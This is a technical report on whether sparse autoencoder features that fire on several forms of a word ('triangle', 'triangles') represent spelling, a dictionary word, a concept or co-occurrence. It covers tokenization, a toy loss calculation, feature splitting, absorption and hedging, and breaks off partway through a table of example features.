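# Sparse autoencoder features that respond to several forms of a word: concept or vocabulary?

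## Background: features, word forms and four possible explanations

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to break the internal activity of a language model into separate parts called features. A feature is one unit of the SAE. Its value is zero on most text, and it "fires", or takes a positive value, on the rest. Researchers usually work out what a feature stands for by reading the passages on which it fires most strongly. For some features, these passages share a word in several forms, such as "triangle", "triangles" and "triangular". The same passages would come up whether the feature responded to the concept of a triangle, which is the obvious label, or to a run of letters, a dictionary word, or words that merely turn up in the same texts.

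The difference matters because a feature labelled with a concept may fail to fire when a writer expresses the concept in other words. It may also fire when the word is used in another sense.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, illustrate both errors with backtracking, when a model gives up one plan during its reasoning and tries another. They show a feature that fires on "wait" whether or not the model is backtracking. The word appears in "Please wait by the entrance", which involves no backtracking, while "The route is blocked; let's return and try another" expresses backtracking without using it.

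Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how common misses of this sort are. For each feature, they had a language model write ten new texts resembling those on which the feature fires, then counted how many of the ten activated it. Of 1,347 features that had scored at least 0.9 out of 1 on a standard test of interpretability, 82 (about 6 per cent) fired on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. But the new texts stayed close to the originals, often reusing the same word, and a harder test with real paraphrases could well reveal more failures. The sample also covers features of every kind, not word-form features in particular.

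### From text to features

A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with an index number. The language model receives these numbers, not letters. It looks up a vector (a list of numbers) called the embedding for each index, and from then on keeps one running vector for every token position. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information from earlier positions to later ones, and an MLP block, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both blocks add their output to the running vector, which researchers call the residual stream. Its value at one layer and one position is the activation that a typical SAE takes as input.

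The SAE then does two things with the activation. In the notation of Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, it encodes and decodes:

$$z = \sigma(x W_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = z W_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $x$ is the activation and $z$ is the list of feature values, one number per feature. Training adjusts the tables of weights, $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$, and the constant offsets, $b_{\text{enc}}$ and $b_{\text{dec}}$. The function $\sigma$ sets most entries of $z$ to zero. The output $\hat{x}$ is the SAE's approximation of $x$, computed from the few remaining entries.

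Each feature has an encoder direction, which is one column of $W_{\text{enc}}$, and a decoder direction, which is one row of $W_{\text{dec}}$. The more strongly the activation points along the encoder direction, the more the feature fires. The SAE then adds the decoder direction to the reconstruction in proportion to the feature's value. Liu and Deng describe the encoder direction as reading from the residual stream and the decoder direction as writing into it, and they stress that the two can differ. A feature might fire on one set of words and push the model's output towards another.

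Training adjusts the weights to make a loss small. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used a loss with two terms, which in the symbols above is

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the sum of the sizes of all the feature values, multiplied by $\alpha$, which the researchers choose. A larger $\alpha$ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. The researchers also fix the length of every feature's direction, because otherwise the network could lower the penalty by shrinking $z$ and lengthening the directions to match. Many later SAEs drop the second term and cap the number of active features directly. The SAEs of Wang and colleagues, for instance, have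 a dictionary of 65,536 features for activations of 4,096 numbers, and keep 128 features active per input on average.

This loss rewards the SAE for reconstructing activations with few active features. It has no term for words, spelling or meaning, so if one feature responds to several forms of a word, that is a by-product.

Features get their names afterwards, mostly from another language model. Cunningham and colleagues adopted a procedure in which a model receives passages on which the feature fires and writes a short description, called the auto-interpretation label. A model then uses the label to predict how strongly the feature will fire on other passages, and the label's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. One of their first five features got the label "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'", with a score of 0.55, among the higher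 scores of the five. So a feature could track letters. But if every passage in the sample uses the word "triangle", a label about the word and a label about the concept will predict equally well, and the score can't distinguish them.

### Why one word is many tokens

Most tokenizers build their vocabulary with byte pair encoding, a method that *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted from data compression. It starts with single characters, finds the pair of neighbouring symbols that occurs most often in the training text, merges that pair into a new symbol, and repeats this tens of thousands of times. Frequent words end up as single symbols, while rare ones stay in pieces. In the paper's toy example, a tokenizer trained on "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider" splits the unseen word "lower" into "low" and "er". Because the method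 uses frequency and not grammar, its cuts may or may not fall where a linguist would put them.

Tokenizers usually attach a space to the word after it, and they treat capital letters as different characters. The word "the" at the start of a line, "the" after a space, "The" and "THE" are therefore separate entries with separate embeddings. Land and Meister (2026), in *Explicit Boundary Markers for Subword Vocabularies*, count up to six such entries for one word. They found that OpenAI's cl100k tokenizer stores 3,784 of the 10,000 most common English words whole, in an average of 4.2 versions each. In the same tokenizer, 5,178 words are a single token either with or without a space before them, but several tokens in the other case. For example, "together" is one token after a space, and "to" plus "gether" without one.

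The overlap is even larger if plurals count. Schäfer, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effect of (Near) Duplicate Subwords in Language Modelling*, found that 35 to 46 per cent of the entries in the vocabularies of several well-known models are near duplicates, which differ from another entry only in a space, a capital or a plural ending.

The model, then, may receive "park" and "parks" as two unrelated index numbers, without their letters, and has to learn from the texts that they belong together. Schäfer and colleagues tested this kind of learning by giving every entry in a vocabulary an artificial twin and choosing between the twins at random each time the entry came up in training. The twins' embeddings started out random, but through shared contexts alone they became more similar, until their cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for unrelated ones) averaged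 about 0.8. So even when a feature's top words are spelled alike, the model may have grouped them without using the spelling. When the researchers merged naturally occurring near duplicates, however, their model generally got worse, which suggests that the difference between "now" and "Now" carries some information.

When a word is split into pieces, researchers must also decide where to look for it. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) took words that a model normally receives whole, cut them in two, and compared the late-layer activation at the last piece with the activation for the intact word. In Llama 2 7B, attention in an early layer carries a signal from the first piece to the last, and the MLP combines it with what is already there. Across twelve models, most of this process happens in the first 6 to 30 per cent of the layers. When "advanced" is cut into "ad"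 and "vanced", the model continues much as it would after the whole word. But the process can fail, as it does when the word is cut into "advance" and "d", the cut a linguist would choose. The model's predictions then suggest that it treats the "d" as the start of a new word.

When a tokenizer splits a word form into several tokens, it makes sense to check whether a feature fires on the last one. Suppose it splits "Parker" into "Park" and "er". The model processes text from left to right, so its activation at "Park" can't depend on the "er" that follows, and a feature that fires there is responding to "Park" rather than "Parker". Firing at "er" would be better evidence that the feature responds to the whole word.

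### Lexemes, inflection and derivation

Linguists distinguish inflection from derivation. Cotterell, Kirov and colleagues (2018), in *On the Complexity and Typology of Inflectional Morphological Systems*, define an inflected word by a lexeme (which stands for its core meaning and part of speech), a slot (such as past tense) and a surface form (the string that fills the slot). Inflection produces the forms that fill a lexeme's different slots, such as "walk", "walks", "walking" and "walked". Derivation makes a new lexeme from an existing one, such as "triangular" from "triangle" or "teacher" from "teach". In this report, a cross-form feature is one that fires on two or more forms built on the same root, whether by inflection or derivation.

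Inflection usually leaves most of a word's spelling unchanged, so it is hard to tell whether a feature is responding to shared spelling or shared meaning. Irregular words help separate the two. "Taught" is the past tense of "teach", yet turning one into the other takes four single-letter edits, while "beach" is only one edit from "teach". A feature that fires on "teach" and "taught" but not on "beach" can hardly be matching letters.

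Word forms can also be grouped by inflection, with "walked" alongside "jumped" rather than "walk". Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, examined which grouping models use. They trained simple classifiers on the activations of 25 models, at every layer, to identify either the lexeme or the inflection of a word. Inflection stayed easy to identify at nearly all depths, while lexeme accuracy began high and fell in later layers. Classifiers trained on labels assigned at random to word forms did about as well as the lexeme classifiers, so the early lexeme accuracy probably owes more to memorised forms than to any real grouping by lexeme. These results are about whole activations, and an SAE could still learn a lexeme feature from those activations, but the results give no reason to assume it will.

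Published methods do not always separate spelling from meaning. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, count inflected forms that share a stem as the same vocabulary item. Liu and Deng go further and treat similar spelling among the ten output tokens that a feature most promotes as one of three signs that the feature is "semantic". One feature that passes their test promotes "trusted", "distrust" and "mistrust". These words share a root, but the last two reverse its meaning, so it is unclear whether the feature represents a meaning or only the root.

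### Four readings of one feature

Take an imagined feature whose strongest passages all contain "park", in sentences about green public spaces. There are four things it might have learned.

The *spelling reading* is that the feature detects shared letters or word pieces. The *lexical reading* is that it detects the word "park" in its various forms, whatever the word means in context. The *conceptual reading* is that it detects the meaning, a public open space for leisure, whatever words express it. The *association reading* is that it groups words because they occur together, whether or not they mean the same thing.

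The top passages fit all four explanations. A probe set of a few more words can distinguish between them: "parks"; "parking" and "parked", referring to cars; the lookalikes "Parker" (the surname) and "spark"; the near-synonym "playground"; "Recreation", which appears alongside "Parks" in the names of city departments; and "parque", Spanish for "park".

| Probe | Spelling | Lexical | Conceptual | Association |
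|---|---|---|---|---|
| parks (green spaces) | fires | fires | fires | fires |
| parking, parked (cars) | fires | fires | silent | perhaps |
| Parker (surname) | fires | silent | silent | silent |
| spark | fires, if it tracks letters | silent | silent | silent |
| playground | silent | silent | fires | fires |
| Recreation | silent | silent | silent | fires |
| parque | perhaps | silent | fires | silent |

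A response to "parks" doesn't distinguish between the explanations, although this is the kind of evidence that a list of top words provides. A response to "playground" rules out spelling and the lexeme, but it doesn't distinguish a concept from an association, since playgrounds are often found in parks. That distinction depends on "Recreation" and "parque". Because "parque" shares its first three letters with "park", a translation in another script would be a cleaner test.

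Some cells depend on definitions. Cotterell and colleagues distinguish lexemes by part of speech, which makes the noun "park" and the verb "park" two lexemes, but the lexical column treats them as one word. By their stricter standard, "triangle" and "triangular" are also separate lexemes, so a feature that fires on both covers more than one. The "spark" cell depends on how the model represents spelling. If "spark" is a single token, it shares no piece with "park", and only a feature that had learned to detect letters would respond to it.

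The car sense is the easiest probe to turn into a large test. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) introduces one called PS-Eval, built from pairs of sentences that share a word, with either the same meaning or different meanings. It tests whether the same feature fires most strongly on the word in both sentences. A dictionary of concepts should give the same feature when the meanings match and different features when they don't.

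A real feature may not fit just one of the four explanations. Features fire to different degrees, and the same feature can look different at different strengths. Cunningham and colleagues describe one that fires strongly on apostrophes and weakly on other punctuation. A "park" feature might likewise respond strongly to green spaces and weakly to parked cars, and whether it counts as conceptual would then depend on the threshold for firing. The same researchers found other apostrophe features, each tied to its own contexts, so a word may be divided among several features, none of which covers all its uses. If a feature doesn't fire on one probe, that is weak evidence, since Tian and colleagues found that some well-labelled features missed texts that human judges could not tell from the originals. Depth in the model also matters, because before any attention block has run, the activation at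 "park" is identical in every sentence, and no feature computed from it could separate green spaces from parked cars.

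## Theory: why training puts several forms into one feature

The training loss does not depend on which word produced an activation, so the reason a feature fires on "walk", "walks" and "walked" must lie in the activations themselves. The usual explanation assumes that the activation for "walked" is roughly the sum of a lexeme part, shared with "walk" and "walks", and a past-tense part, shared with "jumped". A feature that points along the lexeme part could then reconstruct most of the activation for every form of the word.

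### Evidence for a shared part

Li and Subramani (ACL, July 2026) provide broad evidence on this premise. They applied linear classifiers at each layer to the residual stream at the last token of each word, in models ranging from BERT Base (110 million parameters) to Llama 3.1 8B (about 8 billion). To allow for memorised word forms, they subtracted accuracy on arbitrary classes from accuracy on the real labels and called the difference selectivity.

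Their English results for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model that SAE researchers often use, look like this:

| Depth in the model | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection, accuracy | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Inflection, selectivity | 0.13 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Lexeme, accuracy | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Lexeme, selectivity | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.13 |

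Inflection fits the premise. At half depth, the classifier identifies it 96 per cent of the time, 57 points better than with arbitrary classes. Li and Subramani also computed the average activation for each inflection and used the differences between these averages to edit single words. To turn "jumped" into "jumping", for example, they would subtract the "-ed" average from the "-ing" average and add the result to the activation for "jumped". In most models the classifier changed its answer at least 98 per cent of the time, even though the same vector was used for every root. This fits the idea that the model adds inflection as a separate part. But the test is easy to pass, because a large enough push along such a vector will change a linear classifier's answer regardless of how the model uses that vector, and the researchers did not measure the effect on the model's output.

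The evidence for a lexeme part is weaker, because the classifier does nearly as well on arbitrary classes. This is partly a ceiling effect, since the classifier already scores 91 per cent on arbitrary classes at the bottom of the model and can't do much better on the real labels. Higher up, it scores 13 to 16 points better on the real labels, as expected if the forms of a lexeme share a direction. Li and Subramani add that a classifier has far more lexemes than inflections to choose from, so the difficulty of the task may explain part of the gap between the lexeme and inflection results. A sharper test would be to train the classifier on "walk" and "walks" and check whether it assigns "walked" to the same lexeme.

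The shared part may also depend on which of the model's activations are studied. In the middle layers, classifiers trained on the output of attention blocks identified the lexeme only 20 to 40 per cent of the time, compared with 60 to 90 per cent for the residual stream. An SAE trained on attention outputs would therefore probably have less lexeme information to find. Language also matters. In Turkish, which builds long words out of many suffixes, lexeme accuracy fell from 0.95 in the early layers to 0.25 in the late ones.

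### A toy calculation

If we assume the premise is true, we can work out what an SAE would do with such activations. Suppose there are 100 roots, each in the same four forms, all equally common. The activation for a word is the sum of its root part, with a squared length of 1, and its inflection part, with a squared length of 0.1. All these parts are at right angles to each other. The SAE's loss is the squared error of its reconstruction plus 0.1 for every active feature.

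The autoencoder could have one feature per form, which takes 100 × 4 = 400 features. Each word activates one feature, which reproduces the word's activation exactly, so the loss per word is 0 + 0.1 = 0.10.

The autoencoder could instead have one feature for each root and one for each of the four inflections, which all the roots share. That takes only 104 features. The reconstruction is still exact, but two features fire on every word, so the loss is 0.20.

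Or it could have the 100 root features and nothing else. The best direction for such a feature is the root part plus the average of the four inflection parts. The average holds a quarter of each, so for any given form, three quarters of its own inflection part is missing, and a quarter of each of the other three is there by mistake. The squared error is

$$0.1 \times \left[\left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^2 + 3 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^2\right] = 0.075$$

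and with one active feature the cost is 0.175.

| Dictionary | Features | Cost per word | Cost if the inflection part is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per form | 400 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Root plus inflection | 104 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Root only | 100 | 0.175 | 0.25 |

With 100 features, grouping forms gives a much lower loss than assigning each feature to a single form. Single-form features would cover a quarter of the vocabulary and miss the other 300 words entirely, for an average loss of 0.85. With 104 features, root-only still has a slightly lower loss than root-plus-inflection. With 400, one feature per form has a lower loss than both, and no feature fires on several forms.

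Doubling the squared length of the inflection part to 0.2 doubles the root-only dictionary's error to 0.15 and raises its total loss to 0.25. The root-plus-inflection dictionary, which gives the inflections their own features, then has the lower loss. It also has the lower loss with the original inflection part if the penalty per active feature is below 0.075. Both dictionaries contain a root feature that fires on all four forms.

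Suppose instead that two words are unrelated, with orthogonal activations of squared length 1. A single feature for both would point halfway between them and miss half of each, leaving an error of 0.5 and a loss of 0.60 per word. The SAE would do better to give the feature to one word and ignore the other, for an average loss of 0.55. More generally, if two activations of this length have a cosine similarity of $c$, merging them leaves an error of $(1-c)/2$. At a similarity of 0.8, roughly what Schäfer and colleagues found between the embeddings of their artificial twins, the error is only 0.1.

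A sparse autoencoder can group several forms of a word into one feature only if their activations share a direction. Whether it then does so depends on the width of the dictionary and the strength of the sparsity penalty.

A fixed penalty per active feature is a simplification. The loss used by Cunningham and colleagues penalizes the size of each activation, so a weakly firing inflection feature adds little to it. With the same coefficient of 0.1, the loss would be about 0.13 with both root and inflection features and would stay near 0.175 with root features alone, so the inflections would get their own features from the start. The root features would still fire on every form.

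A more serious limit is that the arithmetic is the same whatever the shared direction represents. The forms might share a direction because they share letters, because they share a meaning, or because they appear in the same texts. "Park" and "playground" would also merge into one feature if their activations were similar enough. The theory explains why cross-form features should exist, but it doesn't rule out any of the four readings.

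### Splitting: one feature per form

In the toy case, increasing the number of features from 100 to 400 splits every root feature into four, which researchers call feature splitting. At widths in between, only some roots split. With 250 features, for example, 50 roots could have four features each and the other 50 one each. If some words were more common than others, they would split first, because the saving would occur more often.

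Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a real split of this kind in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. When they looked for features that detect a word's first letter, they found two for "L", one that fires on tokens starting with "L" and one that fires on tokens starting with "l". To find splits systematically, they trained a classifier on the most useful feature, then on the best two, and so on, and counted a split when adding a feature raised the score by more than 0.03 out of 1. Sparser SAEs split more often, as the toy case suggests.

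Splitting can hide the fact that a model represents two words as related. If a wide SAE has separate features for "triangle" and "triangles", comparing their decoder directions would reveal the relation. In the toy case, the directions for two forms of one root have a cosine similarity of 1/1.1, or about 0.91, compared with 0.09 for two different roots in the same inflection.

A wider SAE can also separate things that a narrow one had lumped together. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) describe a feature in an SAE with 4,096 features that fires on "transforms", "transformation" and "transformer". It fires on electrical transformers, on mathematical transforms, and on a question that doesn't contain the word but is about autobots, the robots of the Transformers films. In an SAE with 131,072 features, they found separate features for the word "transform",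 for electrical transformers, for the film franchise, for sequences of geometric transformations and for change in general. The narrow SAE's feature mixes several meanings and responds to more than the word and its derived forms, although it looks like a feature for just those forms.

Peng and colleagues' theory makes a prediction about grouping that contradicts the toy case. They assume that every activation is a sum of a few "atomic" features from a large fixed stock, and they prove that, under certain conditions, wider SAEs recover more of these atoms, starting with the most common. If so, a general feature that splits at a medium width should return at a larger one, alongside the specific features. For example, a root feature that had split into "walk", "walks" and "walked" should reappear in a wide enough SAE.

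In the toy case it never would, because 400 form features give a perfect reconstruction with the lowest sparsity penalty. The disagreement arises because the toy case assumes that the root and inflection parts have fixed lengths, so a single direction can hold their sum. Peng and colleagues let the strengths of the general and specific parts vary separately, so no fixed sum is right for every input. They also limit the number of active features and apply no penalty to activity below that limit.

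The researchers tested the prediction on first letters, with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 features. In the smallest, one feature fired on 88 to 100 per cent of inputs in each of four groups, beginning with "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". With 2,048 features, the general feature fired on only 24 to 39 per cent of the "ab", "ap" and "as" inputs, because more specific features fired instead. With 131,072, a general "a" feature again fired on 93 to 100 per cent, alongside specific ones. The dip disappeared when the researchers allowed the smaller SAEs as many active features as the largest, so the sparsity constraint probably caused it.

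This concerns spelling in embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. Peng and colleagues suggest testing their predictions in the residual stream next. To test them on word forms, one would follow a single root through a series of SAEs in which the width and the number of active features increase together.

### Absorption: a general feature with holes

Splitting produces features that are at least easy to describe. Absorption is harder to spot, because the general feature remains but does not activate on particular words.

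Chanin and colleagues show why training produces it. Let $g$ be a general direction and $s$ a specific one that never occurs without it. Both have length 1, and they are at right angles. Now consider a family of SAEs that differ in one number, $\delta$, between 0 and 1. The general feature has the encoder direction $g - \delta s$ and the decoder direction $g$. The specific feature has the encoder direction $s$ and the decoder direction $s + \delta g$. When both directions are present, the activation is $g + s$, and the two features take the values

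$$z_g = (g - \delta s)\cdot(g + s) = 1 - \delta, \qquad z_s = s \cdot (g + s) = 1$$

The reconstruction is $(1-\delta)g + (s + \delta g) = g + s$, which is exact for every $\delta$. The sparsity term penalizes the sum of the two features' values, which is $2 - \delta$. Training therefore pushes $\delta$ towards 1, where the general feature's value is 0 and the specific feature reconstructs both directions by itself. If the SAE has to keep its decoder directions at length 1, the specific feature's value rises to about 1.41, which is still less than the total of 2 at $\delta = 0$.

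The researchers confirmed this by training a small SAE. They generated data from four known directions, one present in 25 per cent of the inputs and the other three in 5 per cent each. When the directions occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one of the rarer directions occurred only with the common one, the feature for the common direction stopped firing on inputs that contained the rarer one.

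In their main example from a real model, a feature that fires on tokens beginning with "s" doesn't fire on "short". Another feature, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and similar variants, fires instead. Its decoder direction has only a small "starts with S" component, but it fires about five times as strongly as the general feature would, so it adds a similar amount of that information. When the researchers set this feature to zero, the model's ability to name the first letter of "short" dropped sharply. When they first removed the "starts with S" component from the feature, setting it to zero no longer had a significant effect.

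Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, with higher rates in wider and sparser ones. The absorbing features are often what they call token-aligned, meaning they fire on variants of one token, such as "Snake", "SNAKE" and "snakes". So some cross-form features are absorbers, and carry general information that a list of their top words wouldn't show.

The experiments concern first letters, but the condition for absorption should also hold for word forms. If the premise about activations is right, the model never represents "triangles" without the root part. A root feature might then fire on "triangle" and "triangles" but not on "triangular", because a feature for "triangular" has absorbed the root direction. Absorption could also make a conceptual feature look lexical. Suppose a feature detects public parks, but a separate feature for "playground" has absorbed the concept.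 The park feature would fail the "playground" probe, and a researcher would classify it as a feature for the word "park".

The feature for a general direction can still fire when a specific direction is present, only less strongly. When Chanin and colleagues let the strength of the general direction vary a little, its feature fired at 0.22 instead of 1.00 in the presence of the specific one. When the specific direction occurred without the general one 5 per cent of the time, the value was 0.67. A weak response to "playground" could therefore be what is left of a response to a concept, and a high threshold for firing would discard it.

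### Hedging: correlated parts in one feature

A narrow SAE has the opposite problem. It has too few features to represent everything in the activations. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that such an SAE mixes into each feature a little of whatever tends to occur with that feature.

In one of their cases, an SAE with a single feature receives a direction $f_1$ alone in 30 per cent of inputs, and $f_1$ together with a second direction, $f_2$, in another 10 per cent. A clean feature, which points only along $f_1$, leaves an average squared error of 0.100. A feature that tilts towards $f_2$, with about 0.3 of $f_2$ for every 1 of $f_1$, leaves an error of only 0.070, because it is slightly wrong when $f_1$ occurs alone but much closer when both occur. Raising the sparsity penalty doesn't help, because the tilted feature fires no more often than the clean one.

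If $f_2$ can also occur by itself, the tilted feature will fire on it, and the sparsity penalty begins to affect what the SAE learns. In that version, the SAE mixed the two directions when the penalty was low and kept to $f_1$ when it was high.

The root-only feature in the toy calculation is a mild case of hedging, since it carries a quarter of each inflection. Hedging can cause more trouble when it mixes a word with a topic. The activation at "park" contains traces of the surrounding text, so if "park" usually appears in texts about city services, a narrow SAE may blend that topic into the "park" feature. The feature might then fire weakly on "playground" or "Recreation" in such texts. To someone reading its top passages, it would look like a concept, although it is a word mixed with its usual topic. Splitting and absorption tend to have the opposite effect and hide a concept.

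To measure hedging in real SAEs, the researchers took trained SAEs, added 64 new features and trained them further. If the old features had been carrying parts that belonged to missing features, their decoder directions should shift along the new ones as those parts moved out. The directions shifted this way more than chance would explain at every width from 128 to 65,536 features, and the effect was much stronger at 4,096 and below. Since absorption grows with width while hedging shrinks, no choice of width avoids both. The Matryoshka SAE, in which the first few features must also reconstruct the activation on their own, reduces absorption, but Chanin and colleagues found that it brings back hedging because those first few features amount to a narrow SAE.

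### Frequent tokens

The toy calculation treats all forms as equally common, which they aren't. If "walked" made up 70 per cent of the uses of its root and the other three forms 10 per cent each, the best root-only feature would be closest to "walked", with an error of about 0.01 for that form and 0.13 for each of the others.

In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) argue that this imbalance shapes much of what SAEs learn. An activation depends heavily on the current token and its nearest neighbours, even in later layers, and some short sequences of tokens are more than a million times as common as others. An SAE can therefore reduce its error most easily by memorising frequent tokens. In a public set of SAEs for GPT-2 small, they estimate that 35 to 45 per cent of the features mainly reconstruct common single tokens. At layer 8, 76 per cent of the features activated on at least one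 single token presented without context.

They report that the most common tokens each get their own feature, while rarer tokens share a feature with tokens of similar meaning. Width also matters, as the toy case suggests. Features in medium-sized SAEs respond to several tokens, while those in larger SAEs respond to specific tokens. Moderately common words should therefore have more cross-form features than very common ones. For example, an SAE might give "make" and "makes" separate features but "triangle" and "triangles" a shared one.

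Their remedy is to add a table with one learned vector for each token in the vocabulary. The SAE's output becomes

$$\hat{x} = z W_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}} + W_{\text{lookup}}(t)$$

where $t$ is the current token. The table supplies what is typical of that token, and the features have to account only for what the context adds. These SAEs reconstructed activations as well as ordinary ones with about 25 per cent fewer active features, and fewer than 5 per cent of their features fired on any single token without context. The researchers also rated 20 features from each SAE without knowing which type it was, on a scale from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep meaning). The average rose from 1.7 to 3.0 for one design and from 1.1 to 2.9 for another, though they warn that the samples were small.

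This suggests a check on any cross-form feature. The table has entries for "triangle" and "triangles", so it can supply the part they share from their root without any feature firing. If a feature in such an SAE still groups the two words, it is more likely to reflect something about how the text uses them. But if the feature disappears, that is less informative, because the table holds each word's usual meaning as well as its form.

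### Hierarchical SAEs

Splitting and absorption both arise because a flat SAE needs two active features to describe a word as "this root, in this form", and its sparsity constraint counts both. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) describes an SAE that mostly avoids this double count. It has a layer of parent features, each with its own group of 16 or 64 children. A child can fire only if its parent is active, and at most one child fires per parent. The limit on active features applies to the parents, and the children's activity is barely penalized. Because a child can't fire without its parent, the SAE can't use one fewer feature by turning the parent off on words its children cover, as happens in absorption.

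The result is a grouping on two levels. One parent feature, from an SAE trained on Gemma 2 2B activations, fires on "nuptials" and "betrothed", and also on the Hindi and Serbian words for a wedding or marriage. One of its children fires on "divorce", "divorces", "divorcing" and "divorcée". That child is a cross-form feature within a parent that is much closer to a concept. A researcher using a flat SAE might have found only the "divorce" words and missed the broader group.

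On the first-letter test, the hierarchical SAEs showed less absorption than standard ones, and their absorption grew more slowly with width. They also duplicated fewer features across languages. Muchane and colleagues compared the eight strongest features at the end of an English sentence with the eight strongest at the end of its French translation. In the hierarchical SAE, an average of 8.4 of these 16 features had no match, compared with 9.8 in a standard SAE.

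But the same hierarchical design that puts "divorcing" under marriage can also group tokens by sound rather than meaning. For a passage about Peyo, the Belgian cartoonist who created the Smurfs, the SAE used a parent feature that responds to syllables sounding like "pay", with a child feature for the token "Pey".

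## Surveys of features: which word forms fire together

The theory explains why an SAE might put several forms of a word into one feature, but not how often this happens or which forms end up together. Answering these questions requires examining many real features. Cho and colleagues searched 3.9 million features from six language models for those that respond to one word. They took the SAEs from Neuronpedia, a public website that also shows the text on which each feature fires most strongly.

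They call these features "single-token", but their definition covers a vocabulary item and its "morphological variants", so a feature that fires on "follow", "follows" and "followed" can qualify.

### Searching for features that favour one word

For each feature, Cho and colleagues took the 20 tokens on which it fires most strongly. They then calculated a gap ratio, which measures how far the top token stands above the rest:

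$$\text{gap} = \frac{v_1 - v_2}{v_1}$$

Here $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the highest and second-highest activations in the list, so a tie gives a gap of 0. They also calculated purity, the share of the list made up of its most frequent word. Purity ignores capitalization and leading spaces, and the researchers' code also counts inflected forms with the same stem as one word.

Suppose a feature's list has only five tokens. The feature fires at 10 on "triangle", 6 on "triangles", 5 on "Triangle", 4 on "triangular" and 3 on "pyramid". The gap ratio is (10 − 6)/10 = 0.4. If purity ignored only capitals and spaces, just "triangle" and "Triangle" would match, and purity would be 2/5 = 0.4. Counting the plural as the same word raises it to 0.6, and counting "triangular" as well would raise it to 0.8.

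A feature passes if its gap is at least 0.3, its purity is at least 0.6, and its top token begins with a space, which the researchers treat as a sign of a whole word. The imagined triangle feature passes only because purity counts the plural as the same word. The whole-word rule excludes pieces such as "gether" but lets through the start of a split word, such as "Park" in "Parker".

In GPT-2 small, 364 features passed, and 331 of them (91 per cent) were in layer 0, the lowest. The researchers report a prevalence of 1.48 per cent, but they divided the passing features from all 12 layers by the number of features in a single layer's SAE, 24,576. Out of all 294,912 features, the share is 0.12 per cent. Without the whole-word rule, 4,227 features pass, and the extra ones tend to fire on tokens with no space in front, such as word endings, punctuation or words at the start of a line.

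Prevalence falls to 0.47 per cent in Gemma 2 2B and 0.14 per cent in Gemma 2 9B, so these features may be rarer in larger models. But the SAEs also differ in width. Those for GPT-2 small have 32 features for every number in the activation, while those for the two Gemma models have about 7 and 5. In GPT-2 small, prevalence was only 0.8 per cent in SAEs with 4 features per number, so width could explain part of the decline, though probably not all of it. The researchers also report 0.50 per cent for layer 0 of Gemma 2 2B alone, which is higher than the 0.47 per cent total for all layers. This is impossible if both figures use one layer's width as the denominator, but the researchers may have used different detection methods for the two.

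They also used a method that ignores activations and looks for features whose decoder direction matches one token's embedding much better than any other token's. It found single-token features at every depth of Gemma 2 2B, with no more than 6 per cent of them in any one layer. But the method accepts only features whose gap between the best and second-best match is in the top 1 per cent for their layer. This limits each layer to about 164 features, which makes the layers look more alike than they are. The result therefore doesn't show that Gemma spreads across its layers what GPT-2 does in layer 0.

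The words are mostly of medium frequency. In layer 0 of GPT-2 small, 66.5 per cent of single-token features favour a token ranked between 1,000 and 10,000 by frequency, and only 5.7 per cent favour one of the 1,000 most common. Among other features, 26.7 per cent favour a token in the 1,000 to 10,000 range. Dooms and Wilhelm's findings suggest that cross-form features would fall in roughly the same range, but the match is loose because the count doesn't separate features that respond to one form from those that respond to several.

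Cho and colleagues also compared each feature's decoder direction with the embedding of its top token. The cosine similarity averaged 0.67 for single-token features and 0.39 for the others. So when a single-token feature fires, it adds something close to the embedding of its top token. This is consistent with a feature for either one word form or a root, since different forms of a word often have similar embeddings. Comparing the decoder direction with "triangle", "triangles" and "triangular" separately would be more informative. A feature for a single form should match that form best, while a root feature should match all three about equally well.

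### The word families

The researchers list eight examples from layer 0 of GPT-2 small. They chose them as representative, so the list is not a random sample. Six of the eight are:

| Top token | Gap | Purity | Other strong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| follow | 0.40 | 1.00 | Follow, follows, followed, following |
| climbing | 0.39 | 0.73 | climb, climbed, climbs, climber |
| triangle | 0.51 | 0.91 | triangles, Triangle, triangular |
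| sovereign | 0.45 | 0.82 | Sovereign, sovereignty, sovereigns |
| Egyptian | 0.44 | 0.79 | Egypt, Egyptians, egyptian |
| Parks | 0.38 | 0.64 | parks, Park, parking, Recreation |

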